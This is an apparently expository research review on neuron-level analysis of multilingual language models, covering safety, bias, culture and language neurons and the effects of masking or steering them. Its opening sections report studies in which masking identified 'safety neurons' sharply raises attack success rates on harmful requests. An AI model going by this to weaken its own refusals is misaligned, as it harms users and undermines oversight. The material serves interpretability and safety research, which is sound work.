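Models that refuse harmful requests in English often do so less reliably in other languages. Shi, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted Interpretable Safety Neuron Enhancement for Multilingual Vision-Language Large Models*, looked for feed-forward neurons responsible for this difference in models that take both images and text. They tested ten languages, using some requests with the harmful content mainly in the image and others with it mainly in the text. They measured the attack success rate, which is the share of harmful requests that the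 model answers unsafely.

The neuron analysis covers only Qwen3-VL-8B, an open model from Alibaba. For each language, the team averaged each neuron's activation over harmful requests and multiplied the absolute value of this average by the length of the neuron's value vector. This score is close to the one used by Zhao and colleagues. The team kept the 3% of neurons in each layer with the highest scores, then removed those that were also in the top 3% on harmless questions about images. They call the rest "safety neurons".

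Languages with more safety neurons had lower attack success rates, with a correlation of −0.81 for image-based requests and −0.70 for text-based ones. With only ten languages, the 95% confidence interval for the text-based correlation runs from −0.13 to −0.92. Much of the correlation could also come from English and Chinese, which had the two lowest attack success rates for both kinds of request and more safety neurons than the other languages in the middle-to-late layers.

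Masking the safety neurons raised the average attack success rate from 31% to 51% for image-based requests and from 20% to 58% for text-based ones. Masking random neurons from the same layers instead gave rates of 26% and 21%. Accuracy on multilingual maths problems was the same after either kind of masking, so the safety neurons seem to matter specifically for refusal.

Random neurons are a weak control because most have small outputs, while the safety neurons all come from the top 3%. A better control would be the neurons that are in the top 3% only on harmless questions. Each layer has exactly as many of these as safety neurons, because the two top-3% lists are the same length, and their outputs should be similarly large.

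### When refusals help select the neurons

Both lists have the same length $K$, so if they share a fraction $q$ of their neurons, the number of safety neurons is $K(1-q)$. This count measures how differently the model responds to the two sets of inputs, whatever the reason. The harmful requests differ from the harmless questions in topic and format. Shi and colleagues also added an instruction that described the input as harmful and told the model to refuse it, so some of the selected neurons may respond to the instruction.

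Refusals could also affect the count. Suppose a neuron's activation averages 4 on requests the model refuses and 1 on requests it answers, and a neuron must average at least 3 overall to count as a safety neuron. If the model refuses 80% of requests in one language, the neuron averages 3.4 and is counted. If the model refuses 60% in another, the neuron averages 2.8 and is not counted, even though its average activation on refused requests is the same. Languages with fewer refusals would then have fewer safety neurons because of how the neurons are scored, and the correlation would not explain why the model refuses less often in those languages.

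The added instruction may reduce this problem by making the model refuse nearly everything during selection, but only if it works equally well in all ten languages. Using the same number of refused requests from each language would be safer.

Shi and colleagues report the correlation only for Qwen, but it could also be tested in the other two models in the study. For image-based requests in Japanese, the attack success rate was 38% in Qwen, the second highest of the ten languages, and 37% in Llama 3.2, the highest. In LLaVA-OneVision-1.5 it was only 10%, the lowest. If the number of safety neurons explains refusals, Japanese should have few in Qwen and Llama 3.2 and many in LLaVA-OneVision-1.5.

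Their training results also suggest that the exact neurons matter less than the masking results imply. Training only the safety neurons to refuse lowered Qwen's attack success rates to 6.2% and 5.5%. Training the same number of randomly chosen neurons lowered them to 7.7% and 7.3%, which is 94% and 87% of the reduction from training the safety neurons.

### Safety units shared with English

Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) asked in *Who Transfers Safety?* whether other languages rely on the same safety neurons as English. They define a neuron as a row or column of an attention matrix, so their results concern attention units, not feed-forward neurons. They studied English, Chinese, Korean, Thai, Bengali, Afrikaans and Nepali.

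They scored each unit by how much the model's output changed when they switched it off, using 802 harmful requests and model-written refusals. As in the previous study, they kept the top 3% and removed the units that also ranked in the top 3% on harmless requests with ordinary answers. This selection uses the refusals directly, so a unit that only helps phrase an apology could qualify. A language's "shared" units are those also selected for English.

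The table shows how much masking raised the attack success rate, in percentage points, on two collections of harmful requests, AdvBench-x and MultiJail. The first two columns of results average over all languages, and the last two leave out English.

| Model and test | Random units | All safety units | Random units, without English | Shared units, without English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, AdvBench-x | −0.22 | 25.85 | 0.26 | 9.46 |
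| Llama-3.1-8B, AdvBench-x | 1.32 | 36.76 | 0.03 | 6.35 |
| Qwen3-8B, MultiJail | 2.68 | 32.56 | 0.95 | 11.85 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MultiJail | 2.81 | 36.01 | 1.38 | 5.66 |

Zhang and colleagues describe the effect of masking the shared units as comparable to masking all the safety units, but it is only 16% to 37% as large. Masking the shared units has a larger effect than masking random ones, so the other languages rely on the shared units to some extent. The results do not show that most refusals in those languages depend on them.

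Zhang and colleagues also report that languages with more safety units are safer, but their overlap figures suggest the opposite. In Llama, 94.8% of the top units for harmless English requests were also top units for harmful ones, compared with 91.0% in Bengali. If the lists are equally long, removing the shared units leaves 5.2% of the English list and 9.0% of the Bengali list as safety units, so Bengali has 1.7 times as many. Yet Llama's attack success rate on AdvBench-x was 73% in Bengali and 6% in English. Either the lists differ in length or one of the published results is wrong.

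### Bias neurons in four languages

The gap score avoids some of these problems because it compares two answers to the same prompt. Gamboa, Feng and Lee (2026), in *Social Bias Neurons in Multilingual Language Models*, applied it to Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma 3 (4B) and Olmo 3 (7B) in English, Chinese, German and Filipino. Their prompts leave out the group from a stereotyped sentence, such as "___ are always too sensitive about things", and the score is based on the gap between "Women" and "Men". Unlike Liu and colleagues, they do not take the absolute value of the gap. In the earlier example, neuron C, which determines the group the model favours, now scores 0.20 instead of zero.

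They set the 500 highest-scoring neurons to zero and asked the models questions about two people without giving enough information to answer, so the correct answer is always "unknown". A bias score of 1 means the model always chooses the stereotyped person, and 0 means no preference. The table gives the average score before and after zeroing, over the 150 stereotypes with the strongest bias in the unmodified model.

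| Language | Llama | Gemma | Olmo |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.37 → 0.05 | 0.54 → 0.48 | 0.40 → 0.36 |
| Chinese | 0.62 → 0.12 | 0.62 → 0.46 | 0.38 → 0.21 |
| German | 0.21 → −0.01 | 0.58 → 0.37 | 0.55 → 0.52 |
| Filipino | 0.34 → 0.00 | 0.58 → 0.48 | 0.41 → 0.18 |
| All | 0.47 → 0.07 | 0.60 → 0.47 | 0.39 → 0.29 |

For comparison, Gamboa and colleagues adapted LAPE to select neurons that are active mainly on one type of stereotyped text. Zeroing those neurons lowered the overall bias score by only 20% in Llama, 1% in Gemma and 5% in Olmo. In German, zeroing them raised Llama's bias score from 0.21 to 0.30.

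The study reports no control with random neurons, which would help for two reasons. The 150 stereotypes are the ones with the highest scores at the start, so almost any disturbance that changes the model's answers will tend to lower their average score. A damaged model can also appear unbiased, because picking one of the three answers at random gives a bias score of zero.

Llama, which had the largest fall in bias, also lost the most general ability. Accuracy on a set of knowledge tests fell from 53% to 43% in Llama, from 57% to 53% in Gemma and from 41% to 39% in Olmo. The share of "unknown" answers would show whether Llama became fairer or just less capable. It should rise if the model has stopped relying on stereotypes, and move towards a third if the model is guessing.

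### Overlap between languages

Gamboa and colleagues also selected 500 bias neurons for each language separately. Any two languages shared between 6.6% and 30.6% of them. Chinese and English shared 30.6% in Llama, 20.6% in Gemma and 16.8% in Olmo, while Chinese and Filipino shared only 12% in Llama and 6.6% in Olmo. They conclude that the neurons for different languages are largely distinct, and that models encode bias more similarly in languages with a lot of training text.

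Even the lowest overlap, 33 neurons, is far above chance, since two random sets of 500 from Olmo's roughly 352,000 neurons would share fewer than one on average. It is unknown how much lower this is than the overlap within a single language. Two halves of the English prompts might also select rather different neurons, as English paraphrases did for facts.

The prompts also differ in content. The Filipino prompts cover only gender and sexual orientation, while those in the other languages also cover religion, age, nationality, disability and social class. A low overlap with Filipino could therefore come from the missing topics rather than the language or its share of the training text. Restricting the prompts in all four languages to gender and sexual orientation would remove this difference.

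Grammar may cause another mismatch. When two versions of a sentence differ in several words, the score uses only the first word that differs. In German, "der Mann" (the man) and "die Frau" (the woman) already differ in the article, so the score would compare "der" with "die". The selected neurons might then partly reflect grammatical gender.

### Small scores in lower layers

Most of Llama's bias neurons are in its last two layers. *Bi-directional Bias Attribution* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) objects to using the gap score in large models. It argues that individual neurons in the lower layers tend to contribute little to the output, because later layers transform their effect and may suppress it. It gives this as a reason for scoring only the inputs to the model's final projection onto the vocabulary.

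The gradient passes through the later layers, so a low score correctly indicates that a neuron has little effect on its own. But many small effects can add up. Suppose 200 lower neurons each add 0.001 to the gap between "Women" and "Men", and five upper neurons each add 0.04. Each group adds 0.20 in total, but a list of the highest scores would contain only the five upper neurons. High scores are concentrated in the last layers because single neurons have large effects there, but the bias may arise elsewhere.

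Neurons in lower layers do not always score poorly. In the same model, the neurons for disability bias were more common in several early layers, including the first two. The token at which the program scores a neuron may also matter. Gamboa and colleagues' formula uses one activation per neuron and prompt but doesn't specify the token. If it is the last token, the score omits the activations of lower neurons at earlier words such as "sensitive".

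### Neurons for cultural knowledge

Yamamoto, Kumon and colleagues (2025), in *Neuron-Level Analysis of Cultural Understanding in Large Language Models*, scored neurons at every token of English multiple-choice questions about everyday life in 16 countries. A neuron's score at a token is its activation multiplied by the gradient of the correct answer's probability. This is a one-step version of integrated gradients and approximates the effect of zeroing the neuron at that token. The neuron's score for the question is its highest score over all the tokens. The neurons they identified were mainly in the early and middle feed-forward layers.

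They then tried to remove neurons that help with multiple-choice questions in general, by subtracting the scores on versions of the questions with only the answer options and instructions. They also excluded neurons that scored highly on a reading test in which the answer was a country named in the text. They call the remaining neurons, fewer than 1% of the total, "culture-general". Most are feed-forward neurons, but some are attention units.

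The team selected these neurons using questions about food, work and sport, and tested them on questions about education, family and holidays. The table shows accuracy in per cent on the second set and on a commonsense test. Guessing would give 25% on the second set and 20% on the commonsense test.

| Model | Culture, unmodified | Culture neurons masked | Random masked | Commonsense, unmodified | Culture neurons masked | Random masked |
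|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 64.2 | 37.9 | 63.6 | 79.7 | 75.1 | 79.2 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 61.4 | 40.0 | 62.2 | 80.9 | 79.3 | 78.4 |
| Qwen3 14B | 66.0 | 35.8 | 65.5 | 81.8 | 75.2 | 80.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 60.2 | 32.2 | 57.8 | 76.7 | 52.0 | 72.8 |
| Phi-4 | 63.9 | 35.1 | 63.3 | 80.4 | 70.6 | 78.9 |
| Falcon3 10B | 58.0 | 35.5 | 57.6 | 79.7 | 71.9 | 78.9 |

The loss of cultural knowledge is large in all six models and extends to topics that the team did not use to select neurons. The loss is least specific to culture in Llama, which also lost 25 points on the commonsense test. A few commonsense questions involve culture, but probably not enough to explain a drop of that size.

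To find neurons for individual countries, the team repeated the selection with one country's questions and kept only the neurons whose scores were clearly higher for that country than for the others. In Gemma 3 12B, masking a country's neurons usually hurt that country's questions most. On average across all six models, masking the Mexican neurons affected Mexico's questions most, followed by Spain's.

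The model's ability affects these scores too. Yamamoto and colleagues weight each question by the probability the model assigns to the correct answer. Neurons will tend to score low for a country the model knows little about, so fewer of them may pass a comparison with other countries. As with refusals, poor performance could cause the low neuron count that is supposed to explain it.

### One score from many tokens

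Cultural content may appear in only one or two words of a question, which is a reason to take the maximum over tokens. Three made-up neurons and a prompt of 30 tokens show what this choice does:

| Neuron | Scores at the tokens | Maximum | Mean | Norm | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.30 at one, 0 elsewhere | 0.30 | 0.010 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Q | 0.02 at every token | 0.02 | 0.020 | 0.11 | 0.60 |
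| R | 0.30 at one, −0.35 at another, 0 elsewhere | 0.30 | −0.002 | 0.46 | −0.05 |

The norm is the square root of the sum of the squared scores. P might respond to the name of a dish and Q to any English text. P and R tie on the maximum, which ignores R's negative score, and both rank well above Q. The mean ranks Q first, and the norm ranks R first.

Masking usually removes a neuron at every token, and the sum estimates that effect to first order. By this estimate, masking Q would do the most damage and masking R would slightly help. The maximum is therefore better for finding neurons with a brief, strong effect than for predicting which neurons will do the most damage when masked.

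The maximum also tends to increase with prompt length. If the scores are independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.01, their maximum averages 0.019 over 20 tokens and 0.022 over 50. This matters little when all the prompts are in English, but across languages it would inflate the maximum for those whose words split into more tokens.

### Culture neurons and language neurons

Activation rates have the opposite weakness, because they give every token the same weight. A neuron that is active on one word in a 50-token text has a rate of 2%, however important that word is. *Isolating Culture Neurons in Multilingual Large Language Models* (Namazifard and Galke, 2025) nevertheless uses an entropy of activation rates, called CAPE. It applies the idea behind LAPE to texts from different cultures, to separate culture neurons from the language neurons that LAPE finds.

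The CAPE study found culture neurons mainly in the upper layers, whereas the gradient-based score found them in the early and middle layers. Yamamoto and colleagues repeated the CAPE experiments with Gemma 3 12B but could not reproduce the result. Masking the neurons selected by CAPE or LAPE also had almost no effect on performance in their cultural tests. They suggest that CAPE's neurons respond to the typical wording of texts from a culture. Such neurons could affect perplexity, which the CAPE study measured, without affecting answers to questions. Finding culture neurons that don't overlap with language neurons is therefore weak evidence that cultural knowledge has a separate mechanism.

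### Language, training data and prompt content

In all three areas, masking shows that some selected units affect a behaviour, but the comparisons between languages or countries also vary other factors. For social bias, the prompts differ in content. For refusal, translation keeps the requests largely the same, but the models have probably seen far fewer refusals in some languages than in others.

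An experiment by Zhang and colleagues suggests that this training matters a great deal. They trained the English safety units of Llama-3.1-8B on harmful requests and refusals translated into several languages, but not Bengali. The attack success rate in Bengali still fell from 66% to 13% on one test and from 73% to 15% on the other. The model could learn to refuse in Bengali without new Bengali refusals, so its original weakness was not a fixed property of the language. The experiment does not show how much of the improvement came from the additional training and how much from the choice of units.

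Yamamoto and colleagues used the same language for all the prompts that selected culture neurons, so their neurons for Mexican culture cannot simply be neurons for reading Spanish. The effect on Spain could come from customs that the two countries share, or from the model learning about both from Spanish training texts. Asking about Mexico and the UK in both English and Spanish would help separate the effects of culture and language. Masking neurons for Mexican culture should lower accuracy on Mexico in both languages, and masking neurons for Spanish should lower accuracy on both countries in Spanish. A third group of neurons might affect only answers to questions about Mexico in Spanish, since models sometimes answer cultural questions better in the local language.

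## What happens when the selected neurons are changed

In 2024, researchers began testing language-specific neurons by changing their values in two simple ways. Tang and colleagues switched neurons off to see which languages the model got worse at. Kojima and colleagues fixed neurons at the values they usually take for a given language, to see whether the model would start writing in that language.

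### Zeroing and steering in 2024

Tang and colleagues set each language's LAPE neurons to zero in turn and measured perplexity on a million tokens of Wikipedia text per language. In LLaMA-2, perplexity rose mainly in the language whose neurons they had zeroed, although zeroing Chinese neurons also raised perplexity in Japanese, and vice versa. Other models, including BLOOM and Mistral, behaved similarly.

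The damage was less selective when the 70B model wrote answers to open-ended questions. The table gives GPT-4's average grades on a scale from 1 to 10. The last column averages over the other five languages in the table.

| Language of the question | Intact | Random neurons off | Own neurons off | Another language's neurons off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 4.30 | 4.18 | 2.46 | 3.60 |
| French | 4.19 | 4.22 | 2.50 | 3.22 |
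| Spanish | 3.51 | 3.35 | 2.01 | 2.70 |
| Vietnamese | 3.70 | 3.53 | 2.74 | 3.30 |
| Indonesian | 4.16 | 4.42 | 2.84 | 3.49 |
| Japanese | 2.86 | 2.99 | 1.84 | 2.63 |

Removing a language's own neurons lowered its grade by 1.39 on average, and removing another language's neurons lowered it by 0.63. Removing random neurons made almost no difference, so the 0.63 drop is probably real damage, not grading noise. Some of that damage comes from related languages. Removing the Spanish neurons lowered the French grade to 2.57, almost as low as removing the French neurons did.

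A lower grade can reflect a change in the language of the answer rather than a loss of knowledge. In one published example, the model had to write in Simplified Chinese about reaching the summit of Everest. Without its Chinese neurons, it still described an excited climber, but in a mixture of Traditional Chinese characters and English.

Kojima and colleagues took the 1,000 highest-scoring and 1,000 lowest-scoring units for a language, which probably include attention units, and fixed each at its median value on text in that language. They then generated text from the model without a prompt. Averaged over six languages, the share of texts in the chosen language rose from 9% to 88% in a small XGLM and from 12% to 93% in BLOOM-1.7B, but only from 15% to 36% in LLaMA-2 (7B).

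The low-scoring units, which are less active on the target language than on others, sometimes mattered more than the high-scoring ones. Fixing only the high-scoring Chinese units in BLOOM produced Chinese in 1% of the texts, while fixing only the low-scoring ones produced it in 89%.

### Masking by relevance on LLaMA-2

In CRANE, Le and Li use relevance propagation to score every neuron on many texts in one language, then measure how unevenly the neuron's relevance $R$ is spread over the texts. Their measure is kurtosis:

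$$\mathrm{kurtosis}(R) = \frac{\mathbb{E}[(R-\mu)^4]}{\sigma^4}$$

where $\mu$ is the mean and $\sigma$ the standard deviation. A neuron with a relevance of 1 on one text in 100 and 0 on the rest has a kurtosis of 98. If its relevance were 1 on half the texts, its kurtosis would be 1, the lowest possible value. Adding the same amount of relevance on every text changes nothing. Kurtosis therefore favours neurons that matter a great deal for a few texts, and can overlook one that matters steadily for all of them. Le and Li treat it only as a way to pick candidates and base their claim of need on what happens when they set the candidates to zero.

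The base version of LLaMA-2 (7B) was evaluated in each language on a different multiple-choice test with four options: academic questions in English (MMLU), exam questions in Chinese (C-Eval) and reading comprehension in Vietnamese (Belebele). The table gives accuracy as a percentage.

| Neurons set to zero | English | Chinese | Vietnamese | Specificity score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.8 | 34.7 | 37.2 | – |
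| CRANE, English | 34.8 | 28.0 | 28.1 | 0.333 |
| CRANE, Chinese | 43.7 | 33.1 | 33.4 | 0.078 |
| CRANE, Vietnamese | 35.2 | 28.2 | 22.3 | 0.475 |
| LAPE, English | 45.8 | 33.5 | 37.1 | 0.001 |
| LAPE, Chinese | 45.9 | 34.1 | 37.8 | 0.034 |
| LAPE, Vietnamese | 45.5 | 33.8 | 38.3 | 0.000 |
| Random, for English | 42.5 | 31.8 | 36.8 | 0.127 |
| Random, for Chinese | 43.8 | 31.7 | 36.0 | 0.153 |
| Random, for Vietnamese | 44.9 | 32.7 | 36.0 | 0.060 |

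The specificity score combines two fractions. Let $\Delta$ be the fall in accuracy in the target language, $\Delta'$ the largest fall in any other language, and $S$ the original accuracy in the target language. Then

$$P = \frac{\Delta}{\Delta + \Delta'}, \qquad R = \frac{\Delta}{S}, \qquad \text{score} = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Changing the Vietnamese neurons lowers accuracy by 0.149 on the Vietnamese test and by 0.106 on the English one. This gives $P = 0.149/0.255 = 0.584$ and $R = 0.149/0.372 = 0.400$, so the score is 0.475, the highest in the table, even though the English fall is about 70% as large as the Vietnamese one.

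The score also ignores guessing, which gives 25% on a four-option test. The intact model was only 12 points above that level in Vietnamese and 21 points above it in English. Expressing each fall as a share of the accuracy above 25% changes the picture:

| Neurons set to zero | English ability lost | Chinese ability lost | Vietnamese ability lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRANE, English | 53% | 69% | 75% |
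| CRANE, Chinese | 10% | 16% | 31% |
| CRANE, Vietnamese | 51% | 67% | all |

Vietnamese performance falls most whichever selected set of neurons is removed, even the supposedly English set. Removing random sets does not produce this pattern, so a fragile Vietnamese test does not fully explain it. But the model may need the selected neurons for reading comprehension, which only the Vietnamese test measures. Belebele is available in 122 language variants, so all three languages could have been tested on the same questions.

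The Chinese neurons score 0.078, about half the score of the same number of random neurons (0.153). Masking them also does more damage in Vietnamese than in Chinese. A high score is not sufficient evidence of specificity. A mask that reduced the model to guessing in all three languages would score 0.53 for English, higher than anything in the table.

The best evidence for CRANE comes from a second model. Le and Li zeroed the same Vietnamese neurons in the chat version of LLaMA-2, without selecting them again. Vietnamese accuracy fell from 40.7% to 28.7%, while English fell only from 47.2% to 44.3% and Chinese from 34.9% to 32.8%. Zeroing the neurons therefore removed 77% of the model's accuracy above chance in Vietnamese, compared with 13% in English and 22% in Chinese. The English neurons were still not selective for English, since removing them from the chat model lowered the grades for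 written answers by 2.0 points in English and 3.8 in Vietnamese.

### Larger damage from neurons selected by activation

*Decodable but Not Detachable* (Armstrong, Ayoobi and Mukherjee, 2026) found that changing neurons selected by activation caused severe damage, whereas such neurons seem to hardly matter in the LAPE rows of the table. The paper studied English, Spanish, Chinese and computer code in the instruction-tuned models Qwen2.5-1.5B, Llama-3.2-3B and Mistral-7B.

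For each neuron, one study averaged the absolute value of the product that multiplies the neuron's value vector, separately for each of four kinds of text. It then divided each average by the sum of the four to get the neuron's share for that kind of text. A neuron that averages 0.30 on Chinese and 0.05 on each of the other three has a Chinese share of 0.67. The study excluded the 0.1% of neurons with the highest activation overall, then zeroed the 2% with the highest share for one kind of text.

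Removing the neurons selected for one kind of text raised the negative log-likelihood (NLL) on that kind by an average of 1.82 in Qwen, 2.19 in Llama and 3.37 in Mistral. These figures are averages over the four kinds of text, after subtracting the effect of removing an equally large random set of neurons. The rises multiply perplexity by about 6, 9 and 29. The average change on the other kinds of text was close to zero. In Mistral, removing the Chinese neurons raised the NLL by 8.58 on Chinese and 0.013 on English.

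Several differences between the studies could explain the disagreement:

- The outcome is different. Choosing among four options needs much less than predicting every word, and a model can write worse Chinese while still preferring option B.
- The sets may differ in size. In their own study of LLaMA-2 (7B), Tang and colleagues selected about 580 neurons for Chinese, whereas 2% of Mistral's neurons is about 9,200. Size cannot explain everything, because the best 2,293 Chinese neurons already raised Mistral's NLL by 6.09.
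- LAPE uses the gate value, whereas the newer method uses the size of the product.
- The models and their training differ. Only 0.13% of LLaMA-2's training text was Chinese, so that model had little Chinese ability to lose.

Armstrong and colleagues present their larger effects as evidence that a concentrated group of neurons carries each language. They compare their NLL rises with the perplexity changes in earlier work, but the two units are not interchangeable. For instance, a perplexity rise from 6 to 7 is an NLL rise of only 0.15.

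The choice of text may also have affected their results. They describe one set of 96 passages for each kind of text and no separate passages for testing. If they used the same passages to select the neurons and to test them, the selected neurons may be partly specific to those passages. The English passages came from Wikipedia articles and the Spanish and Chinese ones from a collection of translated sentences, so topic and style differ along with the language.

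Most of the removed neurons are not very specialised by the study's own standard, which is a share above 0.60. At most 1.14% of a model's neurons meet that standard, but the four sets together contain about 8% of its neurons, so at least 85% of the removed neurons do not meet it. The sets hardly overlap, but the selection method itself makes overlap unlikely, as Kojima and colleagues' score does. Armstrong and colleagues applied the same method to academic subjects and also found sets that hardly overlapped, but the damage from removing them was not consistently subject-specific.

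The subject experiment is a useful control because it shows that ranking neurons by share and removing the top 2% does not produce selective damage for every distinction a classifier can detect. A linear classifier could identify the subject of a question with more than 85% accuracy, but no neuron had a share above 0.60.

### What an NLL matrix can miss

Armstrong and colleagues also tested maths word problems written in English. The table gives accuracy in per cent on 150 problems.

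| Neurons set to zero | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Llama-3.2-3B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.7 | 37.3 | 40.7 |
| Random | 36.0 | 29.3 | 34.0 |
| English | 37.3 | 16.0 | 32.0 |
| Code | 18.7 | 5.3 | 18.0 |
| Spanish | 32.0 | 29.3 | 30.7 |
| Chinese | 34.7 | 19.3 | 34.7 |

Removing the code neurons lowers the score by 16 to 24 points compared with removing random ones, a far larger drop than removing the English neurons causes in any model. Ordinary English text contains few steps of arithmetic, so the average NLL on it can stay almost constant while the model loses most of its ability to solve problems. Someone looking only at NLL would therefore conclude that the code neurons matter for code and little else.

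Small differences in this table are weak evidence of an effect. Changing the random set of neurons appears to improve Qwen by 5 points, which the study attributes to sampling. The study used only one random set per model, so the range of random effects is unknown.

Chinese neurons seem to matter for maths in Llama but not in Mistral. The study attributes this to the amount of Chinese mathematical text in training, but it assumes that amount rather than measuring it. The same neurons could also contribute to processing used for both Chinese and maths, such as handling numbers or unusual tokens.

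### Output language without better answers

Steering can make a model use the right language without improving the content of its answers. When Tang and colleagues raised the activations of the expected language's neurons to their average values, the share of LLaMA-2's answers in that language rose from 70% to 96%, averaged over six languages. The average grade for content rose only from 3.79 to 3.95. In Vietnamese, the share of answers in the right language rose from 60% to 97%, but the grade fell from 3.70 to 3.57.

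Translation makes the difference easier to see, because a model can produce German words that do not translate the sentence. Kojima and colleagues asked the model to translate into "a target language", without naming it, and set the German units to fixed values. They measured quality with BLEU, which compares the word sequences in a translation with those in a reference translation and runs from 0 to 100.

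| Model and prompt | Output in German, before → after | BLEU, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| XGLM-564M, language not named | 0% → 38% | 0.0 → 0.0 |
| BLOOM-1.7B, language not named | 0% → 56% | 1.3 → 1.3 |
| LLaMA-2 (7B), language not named | 0% → 66% | 2.6 → 17.7 |
| LLaMA-2 (7B), prompt asks for German | 96% → 99% | 32.8 → 24.4 |

XGLM often just wrote "Deutsch" instead of translating. LLaMA-2 did translate, but naming German in the prompt worked much better than changing 2,000 units, and doing both made the translations worse than using the prompt alone. When the prompt and the changed units favoured different languages, the prompt usually determined the output language. For example, fixing the Japanese units produced no Japanese when the prompt asked for German. Chinese was an exception, as fixing the Chinese units made 96% of the output Chinese even when the prompt asked for Japanese.

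Rahmanisa, Andrylie and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Influence of Amplifying Language-Specific Neurons*, found the same contrast in newer models. They set LAPE neurons to the highest average activation that any sentence in the target language had produced. In SeaLLMs-v3 (7B), this raised BLEU for French from 0.3 to 25.0 when the prompt did not name French, but lowered it from 30.5 to 29.1 when the prompt did.

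Their main result, a steering success rate above 90%, uses a weaker criterion. For a sentence such as "Dublin is the capital city of", they compare the log-probabilities of the answer in two languages, and count an intervention as successful if the gap shifts towards the target language by any amount. Suppose the target is Chinese, and the Indonesian answer has a log-probability of −1 and the Chinese one −8. Moving the Chinese one to −7.9 counts as a success, although the model will still answer in Indonesian. A success rate near 100% therefore means that changing the neurons almost always shifts the gap in the expected direction, not that the neurons determine the output.

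For the Paris prompt, steering the output language would probably not help, because the sentence and the expected answer are already in English.

### Adding to an activation instead of replacing it

Fixing a neuron at one value also erases its variation within a sentence. Gurgurov and colleagues instead add the neuron's average activation in the target language, $b_i$, to whatever value it already has:

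$$a_i \leftarrow a_i + b_i$$

Suppose a neuron's average activation on German text is 2, and its activations on two tokens are 0.5 and 3.5. Replacing each activation with the average makes both 2. Adding the average makes them 2.5 and 5.5, which preserves the difference between them but can push an already active neuron well outside its usual range.

The researchers asked Llama-3.1-8B six short questions, such as "Where are you from?", in 21 languages, and tried to make it answer in each of the other languages. They switched off the neurons of the question's language and activated those of the target language, selecting the 5% of neurons with the lowest LAPE. Adding to the target neurons' activations succeeded in 55% of cases, and replacing their activations succeeded in 43%. A more general method, which adds the difference between average activations in the target language and in the rest,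 reached 51%. An automatic classifier checked only the language of each answer, so the success rates do not measure whether the answers made sense.

English was hard to suppress. When the team switched off the English neurons and asked questions in English, Llama sometimes answered in Spanish, French or Russian, but it still gave some English answers even after they had switched off the neurons for several more languages. One reason may be that LAPE found only 151 English neurons even at the 5% setting, compared with 1,965 for German. The method could have missed the relevant neurons, so the remaining English answers do not necessarily mean that Llama has a special preference for English.

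### Small and inconsistent gains on tasks

If a model performs poorly in Hindi because its Hindi neurons are not active enough, increasing their activation should help. Mondal, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *Language-specific Neurons Do Not Facilitate Cross-Lingual Transfer*, tested this in Llama 3.1 (8B) and Mistral Nemo (12B). They fine-tuned each model on a task in English, then evaluated it in other languages, setting each language's neurons to fixed values during its test.

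One task was XNLI, where the model decides whether one sentence follows from another. With LAPE neurons set to their average values, Llama's accuracy changed from 75.0% to 75.2% in Hindi, from 70.0% to 70.4% in Urdu and from 80.5% to 79.5% in Vietnamese. No setting in either model improved accuracy by a full percentage point in any of the three languages, and some settings reduced it.

The results on XQuAD, where the model extracts an answer from a passage, varied more. The table gives the F1 score, which measures word overlap with the correct answer.

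| Llama 3.1, LAPE neurons set to | Vietnamese | Hindi | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not changed | 73.5 | 64.1 | 77.5 |
| Mean | 72.9 | 65.5 | 62.8 |
| 90th percentile | 69.5 | 65.4 | 56.1 |
| Zero | 69.2 | 49.9 | 63.2 |
| 10th percentile | 43.2 | 62.8 | 63.2 |

The Hindi score improves by 1.4 points, but the Chinese score falls by 15 points when the neurons are set to what should be a typical value for Chinese. Setting neurons selected by another activation statistic to the mean raised the Chinese score by 3.2 points. Choosing the best of several settings after seeing these scores would almost always show some improvement, so the setting must be chosen on separate data.

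Mondal and colleagues also fine-tuned only the language neurons within the feed-forward layers, again without improvement. Fine-tuning random neurons instead gave similar results. This comparison is weak evidence about the neurons, because the attention layers and the classifier that produces the final answer could learn the task in every version.

Gurgurov and colleagues report better results from adding activations, with relative improvements of up to 10–20% on translation, question answering and other tasks. They attribute the difference to a gentler intervention, a wider choice of languages and the absence of fine-tuning. The absence of fine-tuning could matter a lot, because an untuned model may give the right answer in the wrong language or format, and activating language neurons can correct that. A fine-tuned model has already learned the format, so there is less to correct.

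Performance in Hindi and Urdu improved when the researchers activated the neurons selected for almost any language. That is hard to explain if the gains come from knowledge of Hindi or Urdu. Adding the same amount to the activations of random neurons would show whether the gains come from language-specific neurons at all.

The average effects in the amplification study by Rahmanisa and colleagues fall between these results. Across six models, amplifying a language's own neurons raised average accuracy on questions about regional knowledge by 0.2 to 1.0 points. On two tests of commonsense reasoning, the average change ranged from −0.8 to +1.3 points. Amplifying another language's neurons lowered average reasoning accuracy by 1.4 to 7.2 points. Some individual languages gained more, including some with little training text, but with so many languages and models, a large gain could occur by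 chance.

The evidence that changing these neurons controls the output language is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it improves the model's ability. This makes sense if many LAPE neurons are in the late layers, where they help determine the wording after the model has largely computed its answer.

### When zero is not "off"

In a gated layer, setting an inactive neuron to zero usually raises its gate value slightly. Mondal and colleagues therefore argue that zeroing a neuron does not reliably deactivate it. They found that zeroing raised perplexity but hardly affected XNLI performance, and infer that the intervention was too weak. Their XQuAD results do not fully support this, since zeroing Llama's Hindi neurons harmed performance far more than setting them to the 10th percentile.

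Rahmanisa and colleagues found that, on facts stated in Indonesian, zeroing the English neurons moved the answer towards English in 84% to 100% of cases, depending on the model. Setting the neurons to the 10th percentile instead did so in 5% to 34% of cases. A plausible explanation is that English neurons have negative values on Indonesian text and that zero is closer to their values on English text. If so, zeroing them could partly activate English instead of removing it.

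Large positive values cause a different problem, because the intervention applies them to every token, including those on which the neuron is normally inactive. A neuron's highest average may also come from an unusual sentence. Later layers then receive combinations of activations that never occurred in training. Kojima and colleagues found that changing more units made the target language more common up to roughly 1,000 to 10,000 units, beyond which the text deteriorated and eventually collapsed. Such a collapse would show that the model cannot handle the new values, without showing that it depends on the original ones.

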